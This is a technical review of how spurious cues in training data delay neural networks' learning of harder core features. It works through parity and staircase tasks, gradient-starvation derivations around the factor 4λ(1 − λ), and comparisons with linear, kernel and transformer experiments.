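Paren found that whether more training data helps depends on the type of network. In experiments on single parities without a cue, ordinary multi-layer networks improved steadily as the training set grew, but Transformers sometimes got worse. In one comparison, a Transformer with twice the width, 30 times as many examples and twice as many training steps did worse than the smaller version. The larger Transformer was learning more slowly because it saw each example fewer times. Its accuracy on the training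 examples was also low, so it was not overfitting. Scaling the number of steps so that every example came up about 320 times, whatever the size of the training set, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

### Image versions

To test whether cue complexity also matters for pictures, Qiu and colleagues used stacked images in which the core feature was a truck or a car. The cue above it was, from easiest to hardest, a handwritten 0 or 1, a handwritten 7 or 9, or a picture of a dress or a coat. They kept λ at 0.95 and trained ResNet-50, a standard image network. As with staircases, harder cues reduced the network's final performance less. The training set had only 10,000 pictures of trucks and cars, so the results reflect both the delay and the limited data.

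Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were far less sensitive to the cue's complexity and to λ than networks that started from random weights. The pretrained networks' correlation with the cue also stayed low throughout training. On Waterbirds, networks that started from random weights failed to learn the core feature at all, perhaps because the dataset has only 4,795 images.

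This fits the idea that a cue mostly interferes with learning the core feature. A pretrained network already has most of what it needs to recognise a bird or a truck, so there is less learning for the cue to delay. Pretraining doesn't always protect a network from cues, though, since Sagawa and colleagues' network was pretrained too. Part of the gap between the two experiments' results may also arise because Qiu and colleagues gave the rarer class extra weight in training, which offsets the excess of landbirds.

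Most earlier work on these image datasets used pretrained networks, so its results may understate the delay.

### Later work on the same problem

*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reused the Boolean data with longer strings and a larger gap in complexity. Its strings have 50 bits, the cue is a single bit with λ = 0.9, the core feature is a staircase of degree 8, and the network has three layers. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, test accuracy was 89.6%, almost exactly what the cue alone would give. Decoded correlation was 0.51 for the core feature and 0.78 for the cue, so the network had learned part of the core feature but made little use of it. The paper mainly compares this training method with another, Adam, which did much better. It compares them at equal training loss rather than over time, so it confirms that networks rely on the cue but doesn't measure the delay again.

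The same paper trained networks on images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1, the cue, with a picture of a vehicle, at λ = 0.95. With stochastic gradient descent, accuracy on the worst group was below 1%, and refitting the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71%. The hidden layers represented the vehicles fairly well even though the predictions followed the digits almost completely.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have proved that a cue can delay learning in one simple case, where the core feature is a parity of two bits and the cue is a single bit. Without the cue, a two-layer network can learn this parity from a number of examples roughly proportional to the string length. With a sufficiently reliable cue, a network trained on about that many examples still follows the cue, getting nearly all majority examples right and nearly all minority examples wrong. The proof requires the minority's share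 to shrink towards zero as the strings get longer, and it doesn't show that the network eventually learns the core feature. For a fixed λ, they ran simulations on strings of 100 bits. When the cue was unreliable enough, several neurons began to pick up the core parity after about 500 steps.

### What the Boolean task leaves out

The task has one cue, clean labels and clean inputs, and the cue and the core feature share no bits. Each of these simplifications could affect the delay.

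Paren built a more general version in which a string can contain any number of parities, each on its own bits and with its own length and reliability. Transformers were better than ordinary multi-layer networks at learning from unreliable features, but worse at learning complex ones, even when those were highly predictive. This suggests that the delay might be longer in a Transformer than in the networks in the original experiments. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters for the same width setting, and the two types also differed in learning rate and regularisation.

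Wrong labels would make the minority harder to use. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong at λ = 0.9. The cue then disagrees with the given label on 14% of the examples, and in about a third of those, the label is wrong and the cue matches the true answer. Memorising such an example teaches the network nothing about the core feature. The software package SpuCo, from the BigML group at UCLA, includes an image dataset in which researchers can vary label noise, feature noise and the difficulty of the cue.

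Errors in the input bits would change the task even more, because they weaken complex features most. If each bit has a 2% chance of being flipped before it reaches the network, the correlation of a ten-bit parity with the label falls from 1 to 0.66. The correlation of a four-bit cue with λ = 0.9 falls only from 0.8 to 0.68, so the cue becomes the better predictor and it would be reasonable for a network to rely on it. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained Transformers on Boolean functions with randomly flipped bits, including a four-bit parity in 20-bit strings. It also constructed an eight-bit function that Transformers fail to learn at a flip rate of 20% because of their bias toward simple functions.

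Qiu and colleagues single out their assumption that the cue and the core feature are separate as unrealistic. In MultiNLI, a widely used language dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "not" and "never" are a cue because they often appear in contradictions. But deleting a "not" usually changes the sentence's meaning and therefore the correct label. In such data, the cue is part of the core feature, so researchers can't vary its reliability without changing other things too.

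## Why does a learned cue weaken the gradient for the core feature?

The initial gradients explain why a network learns an easy cue first, but not why the core feature then takes longer. The delay arises because the network makes only small errors on most examples once it has learned the cue, and gradient descent learns only from errors. Qiu and colleagues calculated how much this weakens the core feature's gradient in a simplified network, and found that the amount depends only on the agreement rate.

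With logistic loss, the gradient on a neuron's weight is still an average of y · xᵢ over the examples that activate the neuron, but each example's term is now multiplied by its error, which is 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct label. At margin m, that probability is φ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the error is 0.5 at margin 0, 0.05 at margin 3 and 0.95 at margin −3.

### Before the network has learned the cue

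At the start, the network's output is close to zero, so every example has an error of about 0.5. The signal on a bit is the difference between its gradient and a noise bit's. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the signal on the cue's bits is (λ − ½) times the Fourier gap for the cue's degree, and the signal on the core bits is ½ times the gap for the core feature's degree.

The core feature's signal doesn't depend on λ, because the label equals the core parity on every example, regardless of the cue. A cue that the network hasn't yet learned therefore doesn't reduce this signal, but it does add a term to the gradients on all the other bits. In the 20-bit task at λ = 0.9, this term is more than four times as large as the core bits' own signal. It is the same for core bits and noise bits, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

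The same two factors appear in a quite different model, from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024), where each feature is a vector added to the input and training uses squared error. If the two classes are equally common, the cue's contribution to the output at first grows in proportion to (λ − ½) times the squared length of its vector, and the core feature's contribution grows in proportion to ½ times the squared length of its own. A longer vector therefore speeds up the early learning of a feature, as a lower degree does for parities.

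LaBonte and Muthukumar also find no suppression at this stage in their task with a two-bit core parity and a one-bit cue. Both features grow exponentially at similar rates, but the cue gets a much larger head start.

### The best prediction from the cue alone

Suppose a network can see only the cue's bits, and outputs γ times the cue. Its margin is γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples, so its average loss is

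λ · log(1 + e^(−γ)) + (1 − λ) · log(1 + e^γ).

The slope of this loss with respect to γ is φ(γ) − λ. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means φ(γ) = λ, or

γ = log(λ/(1 − λ)).

The best such network gives the cue's answer a probability equal to the share of examples on which the cue is right. At λ = 0.9, its output is 2.2 or −2.2, and its loss is 0.33, down from 0.69 at the start of training. More confidence would raise the loss, because the increase on the minority examples would outweigh the decrease on the majority.

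Training seems to move a network toward this point. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of a two-layer network, once the cue dominates, each update to the cue's weights is proportional to λ − φ(average margin), so the cue stops growing at the same level of confidence, when φ(average margin) equals λ.

### The error that remains

At this point, the error is 1 − λ on every majority example and λ on every minority example. At λ = 0.9, the majority's errors have fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, while the minority's have risen from 0.5 to 0.9. The majority makes up 90% of the data, so each group contributes 0.09 to the average error (0.9 × 0.1 for the majority and 0.1 × 0.9 for the minority). The average error is therefore 0.18, which is 36% of the 0.5 for a network with no useful cue.

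For any λ, the average error is 2λ(1 − λ), and dividing it by 0.5 gives 4λ(1 − λ). The core feature's gradient shrinks by the same factor because every pattern of core bits is equally common in the majority and the minority. For a neuron that depends only on core bits, the two groups therefore give the same average of y · xᵢ, and only the total error matters. The factor also holds for neurons that depend on other bits, because the two groups now contribute equally. The network gets the gradient it would get from balanced data, multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ).

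| Agreement rate λ | Best cue-only output | Error on majority | Error on minority | Average error | Core gradient relative to no cue, 4λ(1 − λ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | ±0.41 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | ±1.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | ±2.20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | ±2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | ±4.60 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.04 |

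In Qiu and colleagues' proof, 4λ(1 − λ) is the fraction of the gradient that remains, so at λ = 0.5 the gradient is not reduced. Their description of the gradient as "4λ(1 − λ) smaller" can be misread as giving the size of the reduction.

The result also holds for squared error instead of logistic loss. The best cue-only output is then 2λ − 1 times the cue, which leaves an error of 2(1 − λ) on majority examples and 2λ on minority examples, compared with 1 everywhere at the start. The average error is λ · 2(1 − λ) + (1 − λ) · 2λ, which is again 4λ(1 − λ). This factor equals 1 − (2λ − 1)², the share of the label's variance that the cue leaves unexplained.

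A weaker gradient is also harder to detect. As the errors shrink, so does the sampling noise in the gradient, but only by the square root of the factor by which the signal shrinks. At λ = 0.9, the signal falls to 0.36 of its former size and the noise to 0.6. The signal therefore needs 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many examples to match the noise. For a ten-bit parity and a neuron whose weights all equal 1, that means about 64 million examples instead of 23 million. Raising the learning rate would not reduce this number, because it would enlarge the signal and the noise equally.

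### Gradient starvation

The general idea is older than this calculation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. When a network learns one feature faster than the others, it soon classifies the examples containing that feature correctly. Those examples then contribute little to the gradient, which leaves too little signal for learning the other features.

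The paper illustrates this with two classes of points that form interlocking curves in a plane. In one version, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden neurons learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can just separate the classes, and the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. This didn't change with longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, or a different optimiser or architecture.

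In that example, the easy feature classifies every training point correctly, so λ = 1. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) is then zero once the model has fully learned the cue, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment with digits and vehicles. When λ is below 1, the minority examples keep the factor above zero, so the core feature still receives a gradient, but the model learns it more slowly.

The formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* also describes the network at the end of training, not how fast it learns. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features in a linearised network, an approximation in which the features stay fixed and only their weights change. That approximation leaves out the part of training in which a network learns a ten-bit parity.

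### How the gradient recovers

The factor 4λ(1 − λ) applies while the core feature still contributes almost nothing to the output. For later stages, Qiu and colleagues suppose that the core part of the network adds a margin of γc to every example, and that the cue part adjusts its own output, γs, to whatever value then minimises the loss. Relative to training without a cue, the core feature's gradient is

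2λ · (1 − φ(γc + γs)) / (1 − φ(γc)).

When the core margin γc is 0, this equals 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 at λ = 0.9. For the same λ, it rises to 0.48 at a core margin of 1 and 0.55 at a margin of 2. The network starts to classify minority examples correctly at a core margin of about 1.4, where γc begins to exceed γs.

For very large core margins, the error on an example is close to e^(−margin). The two groups contribute equally at the best cue output, so λ · e^(−γs) = (1 − λ) · e^(γs), which gives γs = ½ · log(λ/(1 − λ)). The ratio then approaches 2√(λ(1 − λ)), the square root of the original factor, which is 0.6 at λ = 0.9 and 0.2 at λ = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues write that the best cue output falls to zero in this limit, but their loss formula implies that it only halves.

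The cue therefore does the most harm when the core feature is weakest. For a parity, this lasts for a large part of training, because the network stays on a long plateau before its predictions improve.

### Why simpler cues cause longer delays

The cue's complexity doesn't appear in 4λ(1 − λ), so a four-bit cue and an eight-bit cue with the same agreement rate weaken the core gradient equally once learned. According to Qiu and colleagues, simpler cues cause more delay because the network learns them sooner, so the core gradient is weaker for more of training.

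Assuming that progress is proportional to the gradient gives a rough estimate of the delay. Let T be the time the network needs to learn the core feature without a cue, and t the time it needs to learn the cue. If λ = 0.9, the core feature learns at full speed until t and at 0.36 of that speed afterwards, so the delay is (T − t)(1/0.36 − 1), or about 1.8(T − t). This is 1.76T when t is 1% of T, 1.6T when t is 10% of T, and 0.9T when t is half of T.

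The training time for parities rises so steeply with their degree that most cues simpler than the core feature take only a small fraction of T to learn. This fits the finding that making an easy cue harder helps little until the cue is nearly as complex as the core feature. But the calculation also predicts almost no delay from a cue that takes as long to learn as the core feature, whereas in the experiments even cues of similar complexity slowed learning substantially, so the timing argument must be incomplete.

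### Two explanations of the threshold near λ = 0.8

Cues with λ below about 0.8 hardly changed the training time. Qiu and colleagues give two explanations for this. The first, based on the initial gradients, fits the staircases but not the four-bit parity cue, whose gradient is already larger than the core feature's at λ = 0.52.

It works better for parity cues almost as complex as the core feature. In Barak and colleagues' formula, a six-bit cue overtakes a ten-bit core parity at λ = 0.59 and an eight-bit cue does so at 0.77. These figures, like the 0.52, were calculated for a single neuron with all weights equal to 1, not measured on a trained network.

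The other explanation was that a more reliable cue is harder to unlearn by gradient descent. Qiu and colleagues don't give a formula for this difficulty, but one possible measure is the core margin the network needs to classify minority examples correctly. Under the assumptions of the calculation before last, that margin is ½ · log((3λ − 1)/(1 − λ)), which is 0.35 at λ = 0.6, 0.97 at 0.8, 1.42 at 0.9 and 1.81 at 0.95. It rises steadily from λ = 0.5, so it doesn't produce a threshold on its own.

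The factor 4λ(1 − λ) fits better because it is nearly flat around λ = 0.5. If training time is inversely proportional to the gradient, a fully learned cue lengthens training by 4% at λ = 0.6, 19% at 0.7 and 56% at 0.8. Training takes 2.8 times as long at 0.9 and 5.3 times as long at 0.95. The curve is smooth, but it could look like a threshold in an experiment with only a few values of λ and noisy runs. The fit is still loose, since a 56% increase at λ = 0.8 is more than "hardly any change".

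### What the derivation assumes

The derivation splits the network into a part that has finished learning the cue and a remainder whose output is close to zero. The parity task has a phase like this, but the staircase task doesn't, so 4λ(1 − λ) is at best a rough guide for the staircase task. Qiu and colleagues assume the split instead of deriving it from the training process, and they expect it to be difficult to prove that the two parts stay separate.

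Simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the split is most accurate when the cue is very reliable. The average margins on majority and minority examples then stay nearly equal and opposite, as expected if the network uses only the cue. When the cue is less reliable, the minority's margin improves during training until the network classifies both groups correctly.

The size m of the cue part's output may also be smaller or larger than the value used in the derivation. The average error is then (1 − λ) + (2λ − 1) · φ(−m). This falls continuously as m grows, so even a half-learned cue weakens the gradient for neurons that read only core bits. At λ = 0.9, a cue output of 1.1, half the best value, leaves about 0.6 of the gradient. If the output grows far beyond the best value, the remaining fraction falls towards 0.2.

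Such overshooting may be common at high learning rates. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on several datasets, including parities with λ = 0.9. Large learning rates made the networks rely less on the cue, which the researchers attribute partly to confident mistakes on minority examples. An overconfident cue part would produce such mistakes, but according to the formula, these mistakes should weaken the core gradient further. The benefit must therefore come from something the formula omits.

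The derivation also assumes that different neurons learn the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealised case in which a single neuron learns both. After the cue has settled, the average error is again 2λ(1 − λ), but learning the cue has also enlarged the neuron's last-layer weight, which strengthens the gradient on its other weights. The core feature then grows at rate 2λ(1 − λ) · log(λ/(1 − λ)), which peaks when λ is about 0.82 and falls to a fifth of that peak by λ = 0.99. In a shared neuron, the core feature can therefore grow faster with a moderately reliable cue than with a weaker one, but a very reliable cue still slows it down.

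## How does the delay grow as the cue becomes more reliable?

The factor 4λ(1 − λ) describes only the moment in training when the network has learned the cue and nothing else. Deriving a training time from it requires following the weights from the first step. LaBonte and Muthukumar do this for their task with a one-bit cue and a two-bit core parity, which they call XOR. Their proof covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer network, with fresh strings in every batch and both layers trained at the same time.

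### Three phases of training

At the start, every neuron's output weight has size θ and a random sign. Each neuron's first-layer weight vector has length θ, so with d input bits, each weight in it is typically about θ/√d in size. Training then goes through three phases. The step counts below leave out constants, and η is the learning rate.

| Phase | Number of steps | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
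| Sign alignment | √(log d / d) / η | Each neuron's cue weight takes the sign of its output weight |
| Cue growth | log log d / η | The cue weights grow exponentially |
| Suppression | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | The cue's growth slows, and the core weights barely grow |

A neuron with a positive output weight pushes the prediction towards +1, so it is useful if it responds to a cue of +1. Half of the neurons start with a cue weight of the wrong sign. The gradient on the cue weight is proportional to the output weight, which is about √d times as large as the cue weight, so the wrong signs flip almost at once.

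After that, the cue weight and the output weight each make the other grow faster, so they grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to λ − ½. That difference is 0.4 at λ = 0.9 and 0.5 at λ = 1, so beyond 0.9 a more reliable cue is hardly learned any faster.

The core weights also grow exponentially in this phase, but they start about √d times lower. XOR affects a neuron's average gradient only through strings where the two core bits determine whether the neuron is active. Such strings are rare while the core weights are small compared with the combined effect of the noise bits. By the end of the second phase, the network's predictions match the cue on nearly all strings.

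The cue actively holds back the core feature only in the third phase. As the majority's margin grows, its error shrinks roughly as e^(−margin). The growth rate of the core weights is at most proportional to e^(−margin) times the square of the largest cue weight, apart from a very small additional term. The suppression is thus exponential in the margin, but the margin grows very slowly, reaching only about log log d by the end of the phase. At that point e^(−margin) is about 1/log d, or 0.14 for strings of 1,000 bits, ignoring constants. This suppression is enough to keep the cue ahead, because the core weights grow only by some power of log d during the phase and would need to grow by a factor of about √d to catch up.

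### What the theorem proves

Margalit Glasgow had proved that a two-layer network learns XOR in about log(d)/η steps when there is no cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar add the cue and let the minority's share, 1 − λ, shrink faster than 1/log d as the strings get longer. They prove that after about the same number of steps, with probability tending to 1, accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples.

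How closely the training time matches Glasgow's depends on the size of the initial weights. If they are very small, the number of steps is the same up to a constant, but the proof requires much larger batches, so the network fails to learn XOR even though it sees far more data. If they are larger, the batches are similar in size to Glasgow's, but the proof covers a training time shorter than Glasgow's by a factor of log log d.

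The theorem covers only a period in which the cue is still growing, so it doesn't show that the network never learns the core feature. The cue stops growing when its margin reaches log(λ/(1 − λ)). The theorem requires a minority share far below 1/log d, so the third phase ends at a margin of log log d, before the cue stops growing.

For any fixed λ below 1, the condition fails once the strings are long enough. At λ = 0.9, 1/log d falls below the minority's share when the strings reach about 22,000 bits. The proof also requires more than (log d)⁵ neurons, which is about 2,000 for 100-bit strings.

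### Simulations with a fixed agreement rate

The simulations are much smaller, with 100 bits, ten neurons, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 strings. With a minority share of 10%, the run followed the theory's three phases, and the core weights stayed small while the cue weights kept growing slowly. With a large enough minority share, several neurons learned XOR near step 500 (about 2.5 million strings), and the cue weights grew and then shrank. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this as preliminary evidence that the network can eventually learn the core feature.

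They suggest that the cue overshoots its equilibrium and then shrinks, which weakens the suppression and allows the core feature to grow. But their own simplified model, described below, suggests that the cue shrinks because the core feature grows. In that model, the cue approaches its equilibrium without overshooting and falls below it only when the core feature starts to grow. This growth reduces the majority's total error more than the minority's, so the minority's errors, which weaken the cue, start to outweigh the majority's, which strengthen it.

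### An estimate of the crossing time

In the simplified model, a single neuron learns both features, and its output weight always equals its cue weight. Once the cue reaches equilibrium, it contributes γ* = log(λ/(1 − λ)) to the output, so the output and cue weights each equal √γ*. The core weight starts at a small value w₀ and grows exponentially at rate R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*.

It catches up with the cue weight after a time of

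log(√γ*/w₀) / R.

At that point, the margin on minority examples becomes positive, so the neuron starts to classify them correctly. One unit of time is 1/η steps, or 20 steps at the learning rate used in the simulations.

Take λ = 0.9 and w₀ = 0.01. Then γ* is 2.20, the cue weight is 1.48, and R is 0.396. The core weight has to grow by a factor of 148, whose logarithm is 5.0, and 5.0/0.396 is about 13. The same calculation for other agreement rates gives:

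| Agreement rate λ | Minority share | Cue weight √γ* | Growth rate R | Crossing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.64 | 0.195 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.18 | 0.444 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.48 | 0.396 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2.14 | 0.0910 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2.63 | 0.0138 | 404 |

For very reliable cues, the crossing time is nearly inversely proportional to the minority's share. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% makes the time 6.8 times as long, rather than ten, because a more reliable cue also leaves the neuron with a larger output weight. The starting weight w₀ matters less. Reducing it to 0.001 adds about 6 units to the crossing time at λ = 0.9 and 167 at λ = 0.999.

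These times leave out the period before the cue reaches its equilibrium. If the cue weight also starts at 0.01, that period lasts about 11 to 13 units at all three of the highest agreement rates. So in this model, almost all of the extra delay from a more reliable cue comes after the network has learned the cue.

The first row of the table is an artefact of the model. As λ approaches 0.5, the cue's equilibrium weight goes to zero, and because the model ties the output weight to the cue weight, the core feature loses its gradient too. At λ = 0.51, the formula gives 150 units, more than twice the time at 0.99. This doesn't happen in a real network, because its output weights can grow along with the core feature, as they do in Glasgow's proof. The formula is therefore useful for comparing reliable cues with each other, but not for calculating the delay relative to a network trained without a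 useful cue.

The calculation also ignores how the growing core feature affects the margins. The resulting error depends on λ but not on w₀. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a full analysis of many neurons as an open problem.

### Scaling in linear and kernel models

In simpler models, one can calculate the dependence on λ exactly. Suppose a linear model receives two ready-made inputs, the core feature and the cue, each equal to +1 or −1, and trains with squared error from zero weights. On majority examples, its margin is the sum of the two weights, and on minority examples it is the core weight minus the cue weight. The target for both margins is 1. After training time t, the majority's margin is

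1 − e^(−2λt),

and the minority's margin is

1 − e^(−2(1−λ)t).

The minority is halfway to its target at t = 0.35/(1 − λ), which is 0.7 without a useful cue (λ = 0.5), 3.5 at λ = 0.9 and 35 at λ = 0.99. In this model, the delay is inversely proportional to the minority's share, 1 − λ, apart from a constant.

The same approach extends to the kernel regime, where very wide networks behave like a linear model built on fixed features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies this regime for linear networks and clustered data. The network learns each direction in the data at a rate equal to the direction's eigenvalue, which measures how much the inputs vary along it. In the example with two inputs, the direction that separates the core feature from the cue has eigenvalue 2(1 − λ), because the two differ only on minority examples.

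The next table compares how three training times grow with λ, each relative to its value at λ = 0.9. The gradient column shows the growth expected if training time is inversely proportional to 4λ(1 − λ).

| Agreement rate λ | Linear model, squared error | Inverse of the gradient factor | XOR crossing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 90 | 32 |

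So all three grow roughly in inverse proportion to the minority's share, though the XOR time grows more slowly by a logarithmic factor.

If the inputs also vary within each cluster, the delay levels off as λ approaches 1, but the final model relies more on the cue. In Lim and colleagues' formula, a variance of σ² within the clusters adds σ² to every eigenvalue. The rate for separating the core feature from the cue is then 2(1 − λ) + σ², which approaches σ² instead of zero. The final model's output at the centre of a minority cluster is 2(1 − λ)/(2(1 − λ) + σ²) instead of 1. With σ² = 0.1, this is 0.67 at λ = 0.9, 0.17 at 0.99 and 0.02 at 0.999.

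*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari et al., 2024) analyses a linear classifier trained on two clouds of points. The cue is which cloud a point belongs to. The core feature is which side of a plane cutting through both clouds the point lies on, so it depends on variation within each cloud. With squared error, the classifier learns the cue on a timescale of 1/(η(v + Δ)) and the core feature on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate, v is the squared distance of each cloud from the centre and Δ is the variance within a cloud. In one example, where the cue is right for 90% of the points, the timescale is 0.12 for the cue and 20 for the core feature.

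Neither timescale contains λ directly, so the effect of a more reliable cue depends on what makes it more reliable. Moving the plane further from the centre of each cloud raises λ without changing the core feature's timescale. Shrinking the clouds also raises λ, but it reduces Δ. Shrinking them enough to raise λ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts Δ by about 70%, which makes the core feature 3.3 times slower to learn, compared with ten times slower in the model with two ±1 inputs. In the cloud model, the core feature varies even among points that share the same cue, so the classifier can learn it from the majority too.

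The models agree better about the start of training. In the XOR analysis, the model of Yang and colleagues, and the linear models, the cue's early growth is proportional to 2λ − 1. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives from this that, in the kernel regime, the network learns the cue first if the cue's strength times 2λ − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength. If the cue is twice as strong as the core feature, this happens when λ is above 0.75. But the early growth rate is little help in predicting how long the delay lasts, because 2λ − 1 rises only from 0.8 to 1 as λ goes from 0.9 to 1.

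How long a trace of the cue remains follows a different law. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study linear classifiers trained with exponential loss, which behaves much like logistic loss once predictions are confident. In their simplest task, the core feature is as easy to learn as the cue, and a classifier trained forever would ignore the cue. They prove that the ratio of the cue's contribution to the core feature's contribution in the classifier's output shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is training time, and is at most proportional to log(λ/(1 − λ))/log t.

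The decline is slow because the cue's output settles near ½ · log(λ/(1 − λ)) while the core feature's output grows only like log t. If both features have the same scale, the core feature's output takes roughly 100,000 units of time to reach ten times the cue's at λ = 0.9, and about 50 billion at λ = 0.99. The delay itself does not grow this way, because the core weight in this task grows faster than the cue weight and the classifier gets minority examples right from the beginning.

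None of these models includes the noise from small batches. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, assume that a network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the cue. In their model, training on the full dataset at every step favours the cue, while training on small batches favours the core feature. If that holds more widely, batch size would change the delay at a given λ.

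### When the cue is always right

The crossing time grows without limit as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1, relying on the core feature gives no lower training error than relying on the cue, and the formula does not apply because the cue has no equilibrium to start from.

The core feature still gets some gradient because it also predicts the label and a larger margin reduces the logistic loss. How much of it the network learns depends on its strength relative to the cue. In the linear model with two ±1 inputs, both weights end up at ½, so the output is zero whenever the cue and the core feature disagree. If the cue's input is twice as large, the cue accounts for 80% of the output and the core feature for 20%, so the model follows the cue whenever they disagree. More training doesn't change these proportions. For a ten-bit parity and a four-bit cue, the initial gradients differ far more, so the core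 feature's share would be much smaller.

A nearly perfect cue can have a similar effect within a limited training time. Yang and colleagues prove that even when minority examples are a vanishing share of the data, there is a limit on how much the core feature contributes to the output on majority examples by the end of early training. The limit is roughly √2 times the cue's noise-to-signal ratio divided by the core feature's. If the cue's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to a target output of 1.

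In a fixed dataset, even unlimited training may not stop a classifier from using the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues observe that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate more images, even when it uses only the core feature. It can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the majority and fitting the few minority images separately. If fitting the minority alone takes a sixteenth of the weight needed for the whole dataset, their lower bound on the final cue weight is 0.5, on a scale where 1 would be enough to classify the majority. As λ approaches 1, the minority becomes smaller and easier to fit separately, and the bound rises towards 1.

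An experiment in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Truong and Truong, 2026) shows that a perfect cue can reduce accuracy far more than a nearly perfect one. Truong and Truong added a coloured border to training photographs of ten kinds of object, with one colour for each kind, and tested the trained networks on photographs without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when the border had the right colour in half of the training images, 74.8% at 80%, and 58.5% at 95%. When the colour was always right, accuracy fell to 10.2%, which is about chance for ten classes. Accuracy therefore fell more than twice as much between 95% and 100% reliability as it did between 50% and 95%. The experiment measured final accuracy, not learning time, and with ten classes even the 50% border is a strong cue.

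### A case where a more reliable cue helps

Reliable cues don't always make the core feature harder to learn. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The core feature was whether the sum was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted the runs in which a network at some point classified all 2,048 minority test examples correctly.

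| Agreement rate λ | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 77% |

The smaller networks behave as described so far, but the larger ones do the opposite. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has learned the cue, the majority's gradients nearly vanish, and the minority's stronger gradients then push a large enough network towards the core feature. They estimate that the minority's gradient is stronger by a factor of at least λ/(1 − λ).

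The one-layer, one-head networks, which mostly remained stuck on the cue, provide a check on this factor. The predicted ratios were 2.3 at λ = 0.7 and 9 at λ = 0.9, and the measured ratios were 2.4 and 8.8. But any network that has settled on the cue should show such a ratio, because its error is λ on minority examples and 1 − λ on majority examples. The factor alone therefore can't explain why the larger networks escape the cue. Their average ratio at λ = 0.9 was 17, though it varied widely between runs.

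The experiment also differs from the Boolean tasks in two ways that could matter more. The networks saw the same 16,384 lists up to 15,000 times, so the failures at λ = 0.5 may reflect memorisation rather than slow learning. The cue is also part of the core feature, because whether the sum is odd or even depends on whether each number is odd or even, including the largest. A network that has learned the cue can therefore already compute one of the five values required for the core feature.

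## When does an easy correlated feature speed up learning of a hard one?

In Chou and Hoang's experiment, the cue was one part of the core feature, and the larger networks learned the core feature more often when the cue was reliable. Work on staircase functions explains how an easy part can help. In this theory, a network can learn a product of 14 bits from a 100-bit string in about 100 million steps if the target also contains products of fewer of the same bits, but training would take impractically long without those shorter products.

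### The leap

When a function is written as a sum of parities in some order, each parity adds some number of new bits to those in the parities before it. The function's leap is the maximum of these numbers, for the order that makes that maximum as small as possible. The sums below are already written in such an order.

| Function | New bits added by each term | Leap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 |
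| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |

The leap can be much smaller than the degree. The first three functions all have degree 4, but only the first has a leap of 4. The third isn't a staircase in the sense used so far, because its terms don't form a single chain. Functions with a leap of 1 are called merged staircases.

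### Why finding one bit exposes the next

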